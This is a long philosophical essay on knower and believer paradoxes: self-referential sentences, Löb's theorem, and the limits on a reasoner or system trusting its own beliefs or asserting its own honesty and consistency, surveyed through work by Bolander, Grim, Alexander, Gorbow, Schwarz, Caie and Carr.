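Circular dependence doesn't always produce a contradiction. "The system believes this sentence" also depends on itself, but it contains no "not", so it can consistently be called either true or false. The theorem about logic programs that Bolander uses, due to Przymusinski and Sato, therefore excludes only paths of dependence that pass through "not" infinitely often.

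The proof constructs a system that believes a regular sentence exactly when the sentence is true. Such a system satisfies all the principles, including self-trust, because its self-trust is never misplaced. The principles are therefore compatible with one another, but the proof gives no reason to think that a system that makes mistakes about trains should trust itself.

Bolander's system doesn't believe D, because no rule supports "the system believes D" and his construction treats a belief claim without a supporting rule as false. D is therefore true. The system doesn't believe "the system does not believe D" either, because that sentence isn't regular either. So the system lacks a true belief about itself but doesn't contradict itself, and if a user asks whether it believes D, it has no belief about the matter to report.

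### A general claim of honesty

Regular sentences allow one agent to trust another on a particular subject. A user can believe that whatever departure time the system believes in is the right one. The variable there ranges over times. Bolander's example of a belief that is not regular is the user's belief that the system utters only what it believes:

B_user(⌜∀x(Utters(x) → B_system(x))⌝).

Here x ranges over sentences, and B_system applies directly to x. For any particular regular sentence, such as "the train leaves at nine", the claim that if the system utters the sentence, then it believes the sentence, is regular, but the general claim is not.

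There is a reason to restrict even this ordinary-seeming claim. A language that can state it can also state its denial, "I have uttered something that I do not believe". Suppose this denial is the only thing the system ever utters. Then it is true exactly when the system does not believe it, which makes it equivalent to the diagonal sentence. Bolander ends his paper with a formula of this form, ∃x(A(x) ∧ ¬B(x)), where A is true only of the formula itself. He proves that adding the assumption that this formula is believed if and only if it is true leads to inconsistency. If the system had also uttered something else that it didn't believe, the denial would be true. So whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on what else the system has said, and not only on the sentence's wording.

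In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the safe set. They allow B(x) as long as the variable is limited to a set P. In the model that Bolander constructs, P contains exactly the regular sentences. The user can then believe:

> For every regular sentence x, if the system utters x, then it believes x.

The principles of knowledge and belief remain consistent for this larger set of sentences. The recovered claim covers what the system says about trains and telephone numbers, as well as "I believe that the train leaves at nine". It does not cover "I utter only what I believe", even with the same limit on x, because that sentence applies B to a variable and so isn't regular. If the system assures the user that it is generally honest, the user's belief in its honesty doesn't cover whether that assurance is sincere.

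Bolander also allows B(x) without the limit, provided that no "not" governs it. This adds sentences such as "the system believes something about love". The addition doesn't help with honesty, because he defines "every" using "not", so "every utterance is believed" means "there is no utterance that is not believed". For this larger set, he proves only that the system believes a sentence in the set if and only if the sentence is true. Deriving the principles from that equivalence, as he does elsewhere, requires a set that contains the negation of each of its members, and this one doesn't.

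| Sentence | Regular | Morreau and Kraus | Bolander's extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system believes that the train leaves at nine. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Among regular sentences, the system utters only what it believes. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system believes something about love. | No | No | Yes |
| The system utters only what it believes. | No | No | No |

### Do operators really escape?

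Grim denies that their grammar makes operators safe. Logicians normally use numbers as codes for sentences, but he uses sentences as codes for other sentences. For instance, "2 + 2 = 4" might be the code for a long sentence about knowledge. He then introduces a symbol Δ that attaches to a sentence, as an operator does. Δ(2 + 2 = 4) means that someone knows the long sentence is true.

If the language also has variables for whole sentences and can describe how the codes work, a version of the diagonal lemma holds. It gives a sentence S that is true exactly when nobody knows S, with "knows" expressed by Δ. A contradiction then follows from factivity, closure and knowledge of one trivial logical truth. Grim shows that his language without the principles of knowledge is consistent if arithmetic is, so the coding is not the source of the contradiction.

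The obvious reply is that Δ is really a predicate. An ordinary operator attached to "2 + 2 = 4" means that someone knows that 2 + 2 = 4, and Grim agrees that adding such an operator to the same language creates no contradiction. But he points out that whoever gives this reply can no longer define an operator as something that attaches to sentences. Whether a contradiction arises depends on how much the language can express. Des Rivières and Levesque can accept this, since they use a predicate and avoid contradiction by limiting the principles.

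Grim's earlier paper raises a problem for anyone who wants both operators and general claims. They can write "everything I told you, I believe" with a variable p for whole sentences: for every p, if I told you that p, then I believe that p. But if the language can also name sentences, it can define a belief predicate, "x names a sentence p such that I believe that p", and the Knower paradox returns. The only ways to prevent this are to forbid the language to name its own sentences or to bring back levels. Grim considers the first option extreme, since any speaker can name a sentence by quoting it.

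He also gives a version of the liar that needs no names. Suppose only the Pope may enter a certain room, and he speaks there infallibly. An intruder slips in and says that someone has asserted a falsehood in the room. Everything else asserted there is true, so the intruder's statement is true if and only if it is false.

Perlis tests operators by giving them the same power to describe substitution that a language with predicates has. His shortest proof introduces an operator Sub(P, Q, A), which is equivalent to what you get by replacing every A in P except the last with Q. Take any sentence P and consider

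Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P).

Carrying out the substitution turns this into its own negation. But the proof doesn't involve knowledge, so it is weak evidence against knowledge operators in particular. An operator that asserts the result of any substitution already works much like an unrestricted truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

Perlis's second proof avoids this weakness. He starts with a weakened treatment of truth and substitution that is known to be consistent, and adds a knowledge operator with factivity, closure and necessitation. He can then construct a sentence R equivalent to "nobody knows R", and Montague's argument yields a contradiction. Each part is consistent on its own, so the contradiction comes from combining them.

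Perlis argues that a system that doesn't combine them would fail to understand ordinary questions about its own words. If it says "Mr. Smith is here" and a user asks why it didn't say "John is here", the system has to compare its sentence with the altered one to understand the question. He also objects that des Rivières and Levesque restrict the predicate only to make it match an operator. A picture of knowledge that justifies the principles should justify them for every sentence, unless it also gives a reason for exceptions.

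Bolander's later proof partly supplies one. Unlike a belief claim about D, a belief claim about a regular sentence ultimately depends on something other than belief claims. The restriction also lets the system talk about language. For example, "Replacing 'Mr. Smith' with 'John' in this sentence gives that one" is regular because it doesn't mention belief. The restriction only partly accommodates Perlis's reasoner, which suspects that it has a false belief somewhere. Morreau and Kraus's extension lets it suspect that one of its regular beliefs is false, but that suspicion doesn't cover general beliefs about its own beliefs, such as "I utter only what I believe".

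## Second response: limit a system's trust in its own beliefs

Restricting the language costs a system sentences that its users want, such as "I utter only what I believe". Another response keeps every sentence, including the paradoxical ones, and also keeps factivity and closure. It gives up the assumption that Ann knows her own knowledge to be factive:

K(⌜K(⌜p⌝) → p⌝).

Whatever Ann knows is still true. She just doesn't know this as a general principle about herself.

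Poggiolesi reaches this response by elimination. She keeps factivity because it is part of what "know" means. She rules out closure as the source of the problem because in 2001 Cross derived a version of the Knower without assuming it outright. That leaves knowledge of factivity. She adds Anderson's argument that this assumption is easier to doubt because of its form: it is the assumption that Ann knows something in particular, while factivity and closure describe what knowledge is like. Anderson didn't think this settled the matter: "Probably there's a more convincing argument here somewhere, but I can't find it."

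Thomason's theorem gives a better reason, because it doesn't assume factivity. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, takes it to show that believing in one's own accuracy is enough to cause the problem. The best reason comes from mathematics, which has a well-understood example of a system that proves only truths but cannot prove that it does.

### Löb's theorem

Let P(⌜p⌝) mean that Peano arithmetic proves p. Proofs are strings of symbols and strings have codes, so P is itself a formula of arithmetic. It has three properties:

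- If arithmetic proves p, then it proves P(⌜p⌝).
- Arithmetic proves P(⌜p → q⌝) → (P(⌜p⌝) → P(⌜q⌝)), which is closure.
- Arithmetic proves P(⌜p⌝) → P(⌜P(⌜p⌝)⌝), which corresponds to positive introspection.

Since arithmetic proves only truths, P(⌜p⌝) → p is true for every sentence p. One might expect arithmetic to prove all these conditionals. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it proves very few of them:

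> If Peano arithmetic proves P(⌜p⌝) → p, then it proves p.

The theorem also holds for stronger theories. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states it for any theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose theorems a computer could list.

For the proof, assume that arithmetic proves P(⌜p⌝) → p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that L ↔ (P(⌜L⌝) → p), which amounts to "If arithmetic proves this sentence, then p". The following argument can then be carried out in arithmetic.

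1. If I prove L, then I also prove P(⌜L⌝) → p, because L is equivalent to it.
2. If I prove L, then I also prove P(⌜L⌝), by the third property.
3. So if I prove L, I prove p, by closure.
4. By the assumption, if I prove p, then p. So P(⌜L⌝) → p.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so L.
6. Lines 1 to 5 are a proof of L, so P(⌜L⌝), by the first property.
7. Lines 4 and 6 give p.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so arithmetic is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "arithmetic doesn't prove 0 = 1" is equivalent to P(⌜0 = 1⌝) → 0 = 1. If arithmetic proved this conditional, by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

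The logician Raymond Smullyan noticed that "Ann believes" can replace "arithmetic proves" throughout the argument. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists the conditions this version requires: Ann can form the sentence L, and her beliefs satisfy closure, positive introspection and necessitation. Suppose she has no idea whether the shop is shut, but believes that if she believed it was shut, she would be right. By Löb's theorem, she believes that the shop is shut. If she also trusts herself in this way about the shop being open, she believes that it is open too. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she trusts herself only about sentences she already believes. Under these conditions, a consistent Ann has to be modest.

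### Reading knowledge as provability

If knowledge behaves like provability, Löb's theorem is an independent reason to reject knowledge of factivity, the principle that a system knows that whatever it knows is true. In 2005 Égré compared three readings of "knows" as "proves", taken from Brian Skyrms, Anderson and Robert Solovay. De Vos and colleagues judge these readings by Haack's tests.

Skyrms builds a series of languages, each with a way to say that sentences of the earlier ones are provable. He applies "provable" to quotations and keeps it separate from the arithmetical coding, so nobody can construct the Knower sentence. His system therefore restricts language and leaves Ann's trust in herself intact. De Vos and colleagues find it consistent but see no independent reason for it. They also think it excludes too much, because it rules out sentences equivalent to their own unprovability,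 which they regard as harmless. But such sentences are harmless only in a system that lacks factivity or necessitation. Skyrms keeps both, so by Montague's argument a sentence of that kind would make his system inconsistent.

De Vos and colleagues think Anderson's levels of knowledge, which allow self-reference, pass all the tests, at least provisionally. Their reservation is that his two kinds of proof, formal and informal, would justify two levels but not infinitely many.

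Solovay needs only one kind of knowledge. In 1976 he studied two logics of provability, now called GL and GLS. GL contains the general principles about provability that Peano arithmetic can prove. Löb's theorem is among them, in the form

K(⌜K(⌜p⌝) → p⌝) → K(⌜p⌝).

GLS contains the principles that are true of provability, whether or not arithmetic can prove them. It adds factivity to GL and removes necessitation. So if Ann's knowledge follows GLS, it is factive, but we cannot infer that she knows this. The original derivation of the Knower therefore fails at line 7, which assumes she does.

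De Vos and colleagues at first find no independent reason to accept GLS as a logic of knowledge, since Solovay wasn't writing about knowledge. They then offer two reasons, the comparison with provability and the fact that GLS proves "Ann knows p" only when Peano arithmetic proves p, so adding factivity doesn't give Ann any new knowledge. Given these reasons, they prefer Solovay's system to Anderson's.

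| Test | Skyrms | Anderson | Solovay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the theory consistent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there an independent reason for it? | No | Yes | Only with the added arguments |
| Does it block related paradoxes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it keep the reasoning we want? | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with provability is open to doubt, and de Vos and colleagues give some of the counterexamples themselves. Catalan's conjecture, that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive whole numbers that are both perfect powers, was presumably always provable in Peano arithmetic, but nobody knew it was true until Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002. Mathematicians also know that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true, although Peano arithmetic can't prove it. This second example is more damaging because they know it by reflecting that Peano arithmetic is sound, and a modest reasoner can't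 reflect on her own beliefs in that way. So the comparison shows that a reasoner can consistently lack knowledge of factivity, but not that Ann, who understands the word "know", lacks it.

### Factive, but not known to be

The justification for necessitation is that if we can prove something, Ann can follow the proof and come to know it. Alexander notes that this works only if she knows all the premises. He therefore divides the axioms into global ones, which Ann knows, and local ones, which are true but may be unknown to her. He applies necessitation only to proofs that use no local axioms.

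Myhill had proposed a different limit in 1960, allowing necessitation only for sentences of pure arithmetic. Alexander's counterexample is an arithmetician who knows only what follows from Peano arithmetic. Goodstein's theorem is a truth about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic can't prove, so we should be able to state the theorem and add that she doesn't know it. But the theorem is a sentence of arithmetic, so Myhill's rule implies that she does know it. The limit should therefore depend on how we proved a sentence rather than on its form.

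Alexander proves that the following theory is consistent for a knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence:

- Peano arithmetic, closure and positive introspection are global.
- Factivity is local.
- Necessitation applies only to proofs from global axioms.

To prove this, he describes a knower who knows exactly what follows from the global axioms, the logical truths and the claims that she knows all of these. Those premises are all true of her, so everything she knows is true (factivity). She can form the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence", and we can prove that it is true and that she doesn't know it. Our proof uses factivity, which she doesn't know, so she can't give the proof herself. She can get only as far as "If my knowledge of this sentence would make it true, then it is true."

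*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2023) addresses the worry that adding another plausible background principle might bring the contradiction back. Alexander and Pedersen call a set of principles generic if it stays true of the knower however much else the knower learns. They use an operator for knowledge and assume, rather than construct, a sentence equivalent to "Someone knows that this sentence is false". They prove that this assumption and local factivity are consistent with any generic set of known principles. Closure is generic, but closure together with positive introspection is not, because a knower could learn p without learning that she knows p. The result still covers positive introspection if the knower also knows that she knows each thing she learns.

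A critic can object that truth is part of the definition of knowledge, so anyone who has the concept knows that knowledge is factive. Alexander replies with a distinction from a 1951 lecture by Gödel. A mathematician might become convinced that mathematics is sound by an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one, and still be unable to prove it mathematically. This reply works if K stands only for mathematical knowledge. But we can also introduce a predicate for everything Ann knows on any grounds. Her conviction that mathematics is sound then counts as knowledge of that broader kind, and we have to ask again whether she knows that the broader kind is factive. Answering with a still broader kind leads back to Anderson's levels.

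### Giving up something else

Ahrenbach thinks we should drop positive introspection. The standard logic of belief includes consistency, closure, necessitation and positive introspection. By consistency, Ann never believes a contradiction, so the conditional "if Ann believes a contradiction, then it is true" holds trivially. By necessitation she believes this conditional, and by Löb's theorem she then believes the contradiction, which contradicts consistency. This is another way to prove Égré's theorem about positive introspection.

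Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the first, Ann believes p only if she doesn't believe that she doesn't know p. The second requires only that she doesn't *know* that she doesn't know p. He rejects the stronger requirement that she believe she knows p, partly because it would bring positive introspection back and partly because a cautious person doesn't regard all her beliefs as knowledge.

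Ahrenbach shows that one can't derive Löb's theorem from his axioms, but they can still lead to a contradiction. Both logics keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, so if the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence" is added, Montague's short argument derives a contradiction without positive introspection. Ahrenbach can't exclude the sentence, because he insists that a logic for humanlike reasoners must allow self-reference.

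In his first logic, belief leads to a contradiction even without factivity. Let S be "Ann does not believe this sentence", and suppose that she believes S. Then she believes that she doesn't believe S. She also believes that knowing something requires believing it, so she believes that she doesn't know S. This violates the condition on belief. So she doesn't believe S, which makes S true. We have now proved S, so by necessitation Ann believes it, which is a contradiction.

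Gorbow also gives up positive introspection in its usual form, but he changes the statement of factivity as well. Instead of K(⌜p⌝) → p, his theory contains a truth predicate T and the axiom

for every sentence p, K(⌜p⌝) → T(⌜p⌝).

The axiom "whatever Ann knows is true" is a single general sentence, and by necessitation Ann knows it. The rules for T block the paradox. They let one infer T(⌜p⌝) from p, or p from T(⌜p⌝), only if the premise has been proved, not merely supposed. Montague's argument begins by supposing that Ann knows G, the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". In Gorbow's theory, it follows that G is true, but one can't then infer G, so the argument stops there. The theory does prove that T(⌜p⌝) and p are equivalent when p is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, which restores the usual form of factivity for these sentences.

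Gorbow proves that his theory is consistent, but also that adding "if Ann knows p, she knows that she knows p" makes it inconsistent. He can add the weaker principle that if Ann knows that p is *true*, she knows that she knows p. Another drawback is that, because of its rules for truth, the whole theory has no interpretation that uses just the ordinary whole numbers. Gorbow answers that every finite part of the theory has such an interpretation, and that any proof uses only a finite part. His theory comes closest to letting Ann endorse her knowledge in general. But even though she knows that her knowledge is true, she can't reason from "I know G" to G.

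Others prefer to deny closure, but Cross argued that this doesn't help. As de Vos and colleagues report, he defined a predicate, knowledge-plus, which applies to whatever one can derive from something Ann knows. Knowledge-plus is closed by definition, even if knowledge isn't. It is also factive, because valid derivations from truths yield only truths. The Knower paradox then returns for knowledge-plus, provided its factivity follows from something Ann knows.

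Gabriel Uzquiano questioned Cross's argument in 2004, and the dispute was over one of Cross's assumptions. Walter Dean and Hidenori Kurokawa returned to the dispute in 2014. Their proposal, like Anderson's, replaces the single knowledge predicate with several. Someone who denies closure can still escape Cross's version by denying that the factivity of knowledge-plus follows from anything Ann knows. But then the limit on Ann's trust is what blocks the argument, and denying closure has gained little.

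### Believing that one's beliefs are consistent

Schwarz argues that Ann can't even believe that her beliefs are consistent with one another, which is a weaker requirement than self-trust.

Let BC(⌜p⌝) mean that p follows, by Peano arithmetic, from sentences that Ann believes. Suppose that a computer could list her beliefs and that they are consistent with Peano arithmetic. Then BC describes provability in the theory made up of Peano arithmetic and Ann's beliefs. BC has the three properties needed for Löb's theorem, so Gödel's second theorem applies: the sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝), which means that 0 = 1 doesn't follow from her beliefs, doesn't itself follow from them. So she doesn't believe it.

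Schwarz argues that this limit can apply to human minds even if no computer could list their beliefs, because positive introspection can replace the assumption that one could. Suppose that p follows from sentences that Ann believes. By positive introspection, she believes that she believes each of them. The derivation of p can be checked in arithmetic. So it follows from Ann's beliefs that p follows from her beliefs, which is the third property. Schwarz's sketch treats positive introspection as an axiom, so Ann has to accept that she has it. He concludes that if she is aware of what she believes, and accepts that she is, she can't consistently believe that her beliefs are consistent.

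On 17 April 2026 a commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out a gap in his argument. Suppose Ann has exactly one mathematical belief, that 0 = 0, and also believes that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. The second belief is about Ann and isn't a mathematical belief. She needn't believe the formal sentence ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝), so Schwarz's result doesn't apply to what she does believe. He needs the further premise that anyone who believes their mathematical beliefs are consistent also believes the corresponding formal sentence.

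The commenter thinks this premise is false. If Ann has finitely many arithmetical beliefs, the obvious way to define "Ann believes x" in arithmetic is to list their codes. The formal sentence then contains those codes, and a sentence that contains a large number normally has a larger code than that number. So the formal sentence has a larger code than any on the list, and Ann doesn't believe it, regardless of Gödel's theorem.

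Two days later Schwarz conceded the gap. He still suspected a real paradox but wasn't sure how to develop it. He also found it odd in itself that the formal sentence can't even *follow* from Ann's beliefs, and the commenter agreed that this is surprising.

The objection is strongest when Ann's beliefs about herself use a different vocabulary from the formal sentence. If her language has its own predicate B, "my beliefs are consistent" becomes a short sentence that doesn't list any codes. If B also covers her beliefs about her beliefs, the claim that they are consistent falls within its scope. The argument from positive introspection then applies, as long as she accepts that she has it.

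A result of Alexander's also depends on how a system describes itself. In his summary, a truthful machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness, but not both. Its code is the number of a program that lists what it knows. If the machine knows its code, it can translate "I know p" into an arithmetical statement about that program. If it also knew that it was truthful, it would know that the program never lists 0 = 1, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Carlson had already shown that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code. Alexander constructed a truthful machine that knows exactly which code it has but doesn't know that it is truthful. His construction uses a knowledge operator, and he left the version with a predicate to later work.

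### What a system loses

A modest system loses little in ordinary use. It can report what it believes, give its reasons and act on its beliefs. It lacks only the guarantee, for sentences it hasn't settled, that they will be true if it comes to believe them.

Such a guarantee would be useful when a system knows that it reached a conclusion but no longer has the grounds for it. Suppose that Ann's mathematical beliefs are the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and she finds a note in her own handwriting that reads "Proved p today", without the proof. She trusts the note, so she accepts that arithmetic proves p. To conclude p, she also needs P(⌜p⌝) → p, but by Löb's theorem she has it only if she can prove p anyway, so she has to find the proof again. A system that relies on its later conclusions, or on a successor's, faces the same difficulty.

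A modest system also can't assure a user that its own beliefs are consistent. It may have no belief about this to report, even if they are. The user can still believe that they are consistent, for reasons that come from outside the system. Alexander argues that a truthful machine which knows its own code could be useful even without knowing that it is truthful. He refuses to call it a mere "believing machine", since that would suggest that it might assert falsehoods. However, the machine's truthfulness can reassure a user only if someone other than the machine has checked it.

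The more serious loss is that the system doesn't accept its own methods as reliable. Poggiolesi reports Myhill's view that anyone who uses certain methods of proof and can state them is committed to the claim that they never lead to a false conclusion. Modest Ann relies on arithmetic every day but doesn't accept that it is reliable. Her position is logically consistent, but it is hard to see why she keeps using arithmetic.

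Ann can accept the commitment by adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to her beliefs. This gives her a stronger theory. She can't prove that theory's consistency either, but she can add it as another belief, and so on. De Vos and colleagues regard the resulting series of theories as a natural picture of growing knowledge. At each stage, Ann can endorse the theory she started from but not the one she now uses.

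Schwarz doubts that any such adjustment addresses the underlying problem. He thinks the principles we would have to give up to avoid the paradoxes are part of our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief, and that those concepts are therefore slightly inconsistent. The inconsistency does no harm in most contexts, but he wouldn't rest a serious philosophical argument on these concepts.

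## Third response: accept unsettled or incoherent belief

We can restrict Ann's language or her self-trust and still assume that there is always a fact about whether she believes a given sentence, and that an ideal reasoner's beliefs are coherent. Some philosophers think paradoxical sentences give us reason to drop one of these assumptions.

### A sentence with no good answer

The usual test case is

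> N: I do not believe that N is true.

Philosophers call this the Buridan–Burge sentence. Jean Buridan discussed a close relative of it in the Middle Ages, and Tyler Burge returned to the problem in papers of 1978 and 1984. Suppose Ann is consistent and notices what she does and doesn't believe.

- If she believes that N is true, she notices this belief. But N denies that she has it, so she can see that N is false, and her beliefs conflict.
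- If she believes that N is false, then, being consistent, she doesn't believe that it is true. She notices this too. But that is exactly what N means, so she has everything she needs to conclude that N is true.
- If she suspends judgment, she again doesn't believe that N is true, notices this, and has the same reason to conclude that it is.

Suspending judgment is normally safe when the evidence is poor. It fails here because N is about whether Ann lacks a certain belief, and she lacks that belief if she suspends judgment.

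The argument works only if rationality itself requires Ann to notice her own state. If she noticed it only because she was built to, her trouble would be no more puzzling than that of someone built to believe contradictions. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires this. Many have tried to derive the requirement from the absurdity of thinking "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", but Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, finds that none of the derivations he considers succeeds. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even gross ignorance of one's beliefs needn't expose one to a sure loss in betting. But the paradox requires only that Ann not ignore something obvious about one sentence she is thinking about, not that she know all her beliefs.

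### Context and blindspots

Burge generally handles paradoxes of this kind by treating "true" as dependent on context, somewhat like "here". When Ann first considers N, the word covers only some sentences, and N isn't one of them. When she later reflects that N was true after all, she uses the word more broadly, so she doesn't contradict what she thought earlier. These are Tarski's levels again, except that context sets the level instead of a subscript. Buridan's own example, "You do not believe this sentence", doesn't contain the word "true", so "believe" would also have to depend on context.

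The philosopher Roy Sorensen starts from less strange sentences. "It's raining, but Ann doesn't believe it" may well be true, and anyone else can believe it, but Ann can't, at least while she is rational and knows her own mind. Sorensen calls such a sentence a blindspot for her, meaning a consistent proposition toward which a particular person can't take a particular attitude at a particular time. Ann can still hope or fear that it is raining without her believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that her rationality causes the limitation.

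A claim that one of several blindspots is true is usually not itself a blindspot. For example, Ann can believe that either the number of stars is even and she doesn't believe it is, or the number is odd and she doesn't believe it is. Sorensen uses this to solve the surprise test. The teacher's announcement has one part for each possible day, such as "the test is on Friday and you won't know it beforehand", and it is true if any one part is. On Sunday the students can know the announcement is true. If Thursday passes without a test, only the Friday part can still be true, and that part is a blindspot for the students. They no longer know the announcement is true, though they have forgotten nothing, so a Friday test surprises them. The teacher's colleagues can still know it is true, even with no more evidence than the students.

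Blindspots explain why Ann can't believe N, but not what she should do instead. She can decline to believe the sentence about rain, and when she notices that she doesn't believe it, she has learned only half of it, since she still has no reason to think that it's raining. But when she notices that she doesn't believe N, she has learned all of it.

### Unsettled belief

All three options assumed that Ann either believes N or doesn't. In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) argues that this assumption can fail. It may be indeterminate whether she believes N, roughly as it may be indeterminate whether a colour between red and orange is red. The argument against Ann considered each case in turn, but if we can't assert that she either believes N or doesn't, we can't conclude that one of the cases must hold, and she can be both consistent and aware of her own mind.

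Indeterminate belief differs from both suspended judgment and a credence of 0.5. Someone who suspends judgment definitely doesn't believe the sentence, and that was enough to restart the argument.

Many philosophers respond to the liar by giving up part of classical logic, often the law of excluded middle, "p or not p". Caie argues that philosophers who do this should allow the same failure in descriptions of Ann's mind, because, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of a person that makes her most rational, and here that description leaves her belief unsettled. Someone committed to classical logic can reply that no such description could be correct, but that reply isn't available to those who have already given up part of classical logic because of the liar.

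They do have to change their minds about the right attitude to a liar sentence. One common view is that we should reject both it and its negation. Caie shows that this and the other usual views bring the paradox of belief back. For example, if Ann rejects N, she doesn't believe it, and she can notice that she doesn't. He concludes that her belief should have the same status as the sentence, so if N is indeterminate, it should be indeterminate whether she believes it.

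Whether a mind can be in such a state depends on what beliefs are. If each belief is a separate item in the head, it is hard to see how its presence could be unsettled. Caie finds unsettled belief easier to accommodate on a holistic view, where Ann has one overall state that divides the possibilities into those she takes seriously and those she doesn't. On this view, "Ann believes p" describes part of that division.

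The more serious worry is that the problem returns with a new sentence, such as "I do not *determinately* believe this sentence". If it is indeterminate whether Ann believes this sentence, then she doesn't determinately believe it, so it is true. If she can see this, she ought to believe it. Caie's defender has to respond that it is also indeterminate whether her belief is indeterminate, and so on forever. That is a lot of mental states to posit for one sentence, though people who accept credences already accept infinitely many states between 0 and 1. Bowen (2021) finds a similar problem for a liar sentence about probability and also answers it with indeterminate attitudes.

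### Unsettled requirements

Nick Leonard treats Ann's beliefs as settled and the rules of rationality as indeterminate. In *Normative indeterminacy in the epistemic domain*, Leonard and Cariani introduce the idea with a logic student who correctly works out that a complicated sentence is a logical truth. Her professor then tells her that somebody slipped her a drug that ruins logical reasoning. The drug was actually a placebo. Coherence requires her to be certain of the logical truth, but respecting the evidence about her own reliability requires her to be much less confident.

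Leonard and Cariani conclude that it is indeterminate which rule binds her. They object to letting her follow whichever rule she likes, because the same person with the same evidence could then permissibly be either certain of the sentence or nearly certain that it's false. One could instead rank the rules, but often nothing seems to determine the ranking, even when we fill in all the details of the case. Each way of settling the conflict, which they call a resolution, gives definite instructions. Whatever every resolution requires is definitely required. If only some resolutions require something, it is neither definitely required nor definitely optional.

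In Ann's case, the rule that her beliefs be consistent conflicts with the rule that she notice her own state. If consistency takes priority, she doesn't believe N and is excused from noticing that she doesn't. If noticing takes priority, she is excused for the contradiction that follows. She definitely has to satisfy one rule or the other, but no fact settles which.

This view departs less from common sense than Caie's, because "Does Ann believe N?" still has a definite answer. But it gives her less guidance about what to believe. It implies only that whatever she does about N won't be definitely wrong, as long as she satisfies one of the two rules. A defender can reply that a theory of rationality doesn't have to supply an answer where there isn't one.

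### When incoherent credences are more accurate

Perhaps Ann would do better to have a degree of belief, or credence, rather than a plain belief. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so her credences in a sentence and in its negation have to add up to 1. Consider

> L: My credence in L is below 0.5.

We can score her credences by squared error, where a lower score is better. Each true sentence adds (1 − credence)² to her score, and each false one adds credence².

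| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | Coherent? | L is | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes | true | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | false | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

Ann's best coherent option is a credence of 0.5 in both L and not-L, for a total penalty of 0.50. But if her credence in L is 0.5, L is false, so she can reduce the penalty to 0.25 by becoming certain of not-L. Coherence would then require her to lower her credence in L to 0, which would make L true, so she does best by leaving it at 0.5. No pair of credences has a penalty below 0.25, because her credence in L alone always adds at least that much.

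Caie used examples of this kind in 2013 to argue that incoherent credences can be rational. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, replies that the argument depends on how we compare Ann's credences with the alternatives. Caie compares how accurate each set of credences would be if Ann adopted it. James Joyce, in the standard accuracy argument for coherence, treats each set of credences as a list of numbers and compares the accuracy of two lists at every possible world, including worlds where Ann doesn't have those credences.

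The two methods give different results for Ann's incoherent pair, 0.5 and 1, when it is compared with the coherent pair 0.25 and 0.75. If L is true, the incoherent pair has an inaccuracy of 1.25 and the coherent pair 1.125. If L is false, the figures are 0.25 and 0.125. The coherent pair is therefore closer to the truth whether or not L is true. But if Ann adopted it, her credence in L would be below 0.5, so L would be true and her inaccuracy would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

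Carr sides with Joyce's method because she thinks rational belief should match the world rather than change the world to match it. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you'll do it. If only your resulting accuracy matters, you must be certain that you'll succeed or certain that you'll fail, since only those credences guarantee perfect accuracy. But the teacher's information doesn't favour success over failure, and it would be strange if it supported certainty in either direction and nothing in between. Carr concludes that the most accurate credences can differ from those the evidence supports, and that it is rational to follow the evidence.

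Joyce proposes a compromise for cases like L: adopting the incoherent credences could be a good move even though it puts Ann in an irrational state. He compares this to taking a pill that makes you choose irrationally but is still worth taking. Carr answers that the compromise doesn't work for the handstand. Certainty of success is a coherent state, so only the way you reached it can be criticised, and Joyce's compromise would recommend reaching it that way.

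Carr's position also has a problem, which she admits. If credences needn't aim at being accurate when someone has them, it's no longer clear why Ann should care that some other list of numbers scores better at every world, so Joyce's comparison needs a new justification. Carr also accepts that any coherent credence in a self-defeating sentence is unstable, because once Ann knows her credence, she can work out whether the sentence is true and has reason to change that credence. So Carr's reply undermines Caie's case for incoherence without giving Ann a credence she could keep.

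### Believing that one is usually wrong

Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it when it's false and doesn't believe it when it's true. Ann is an anti-expert about N whatever she does. An outsider who can see whether she believes N can tell from this whether N is true, but Ann can't use her own beliefs in this way.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, argue that no one can reasonably consider themselves an anti-expert. The reasoning is simplest for plain belief. Suppose Ann knows whether she believes p. If she believes it, she is an anti-expert about p only if p is false, but she thinks p is true. If she doesn't believe it, she is an anti-expert only if p is true, so to accept that she is one, she would have to believe p after all.

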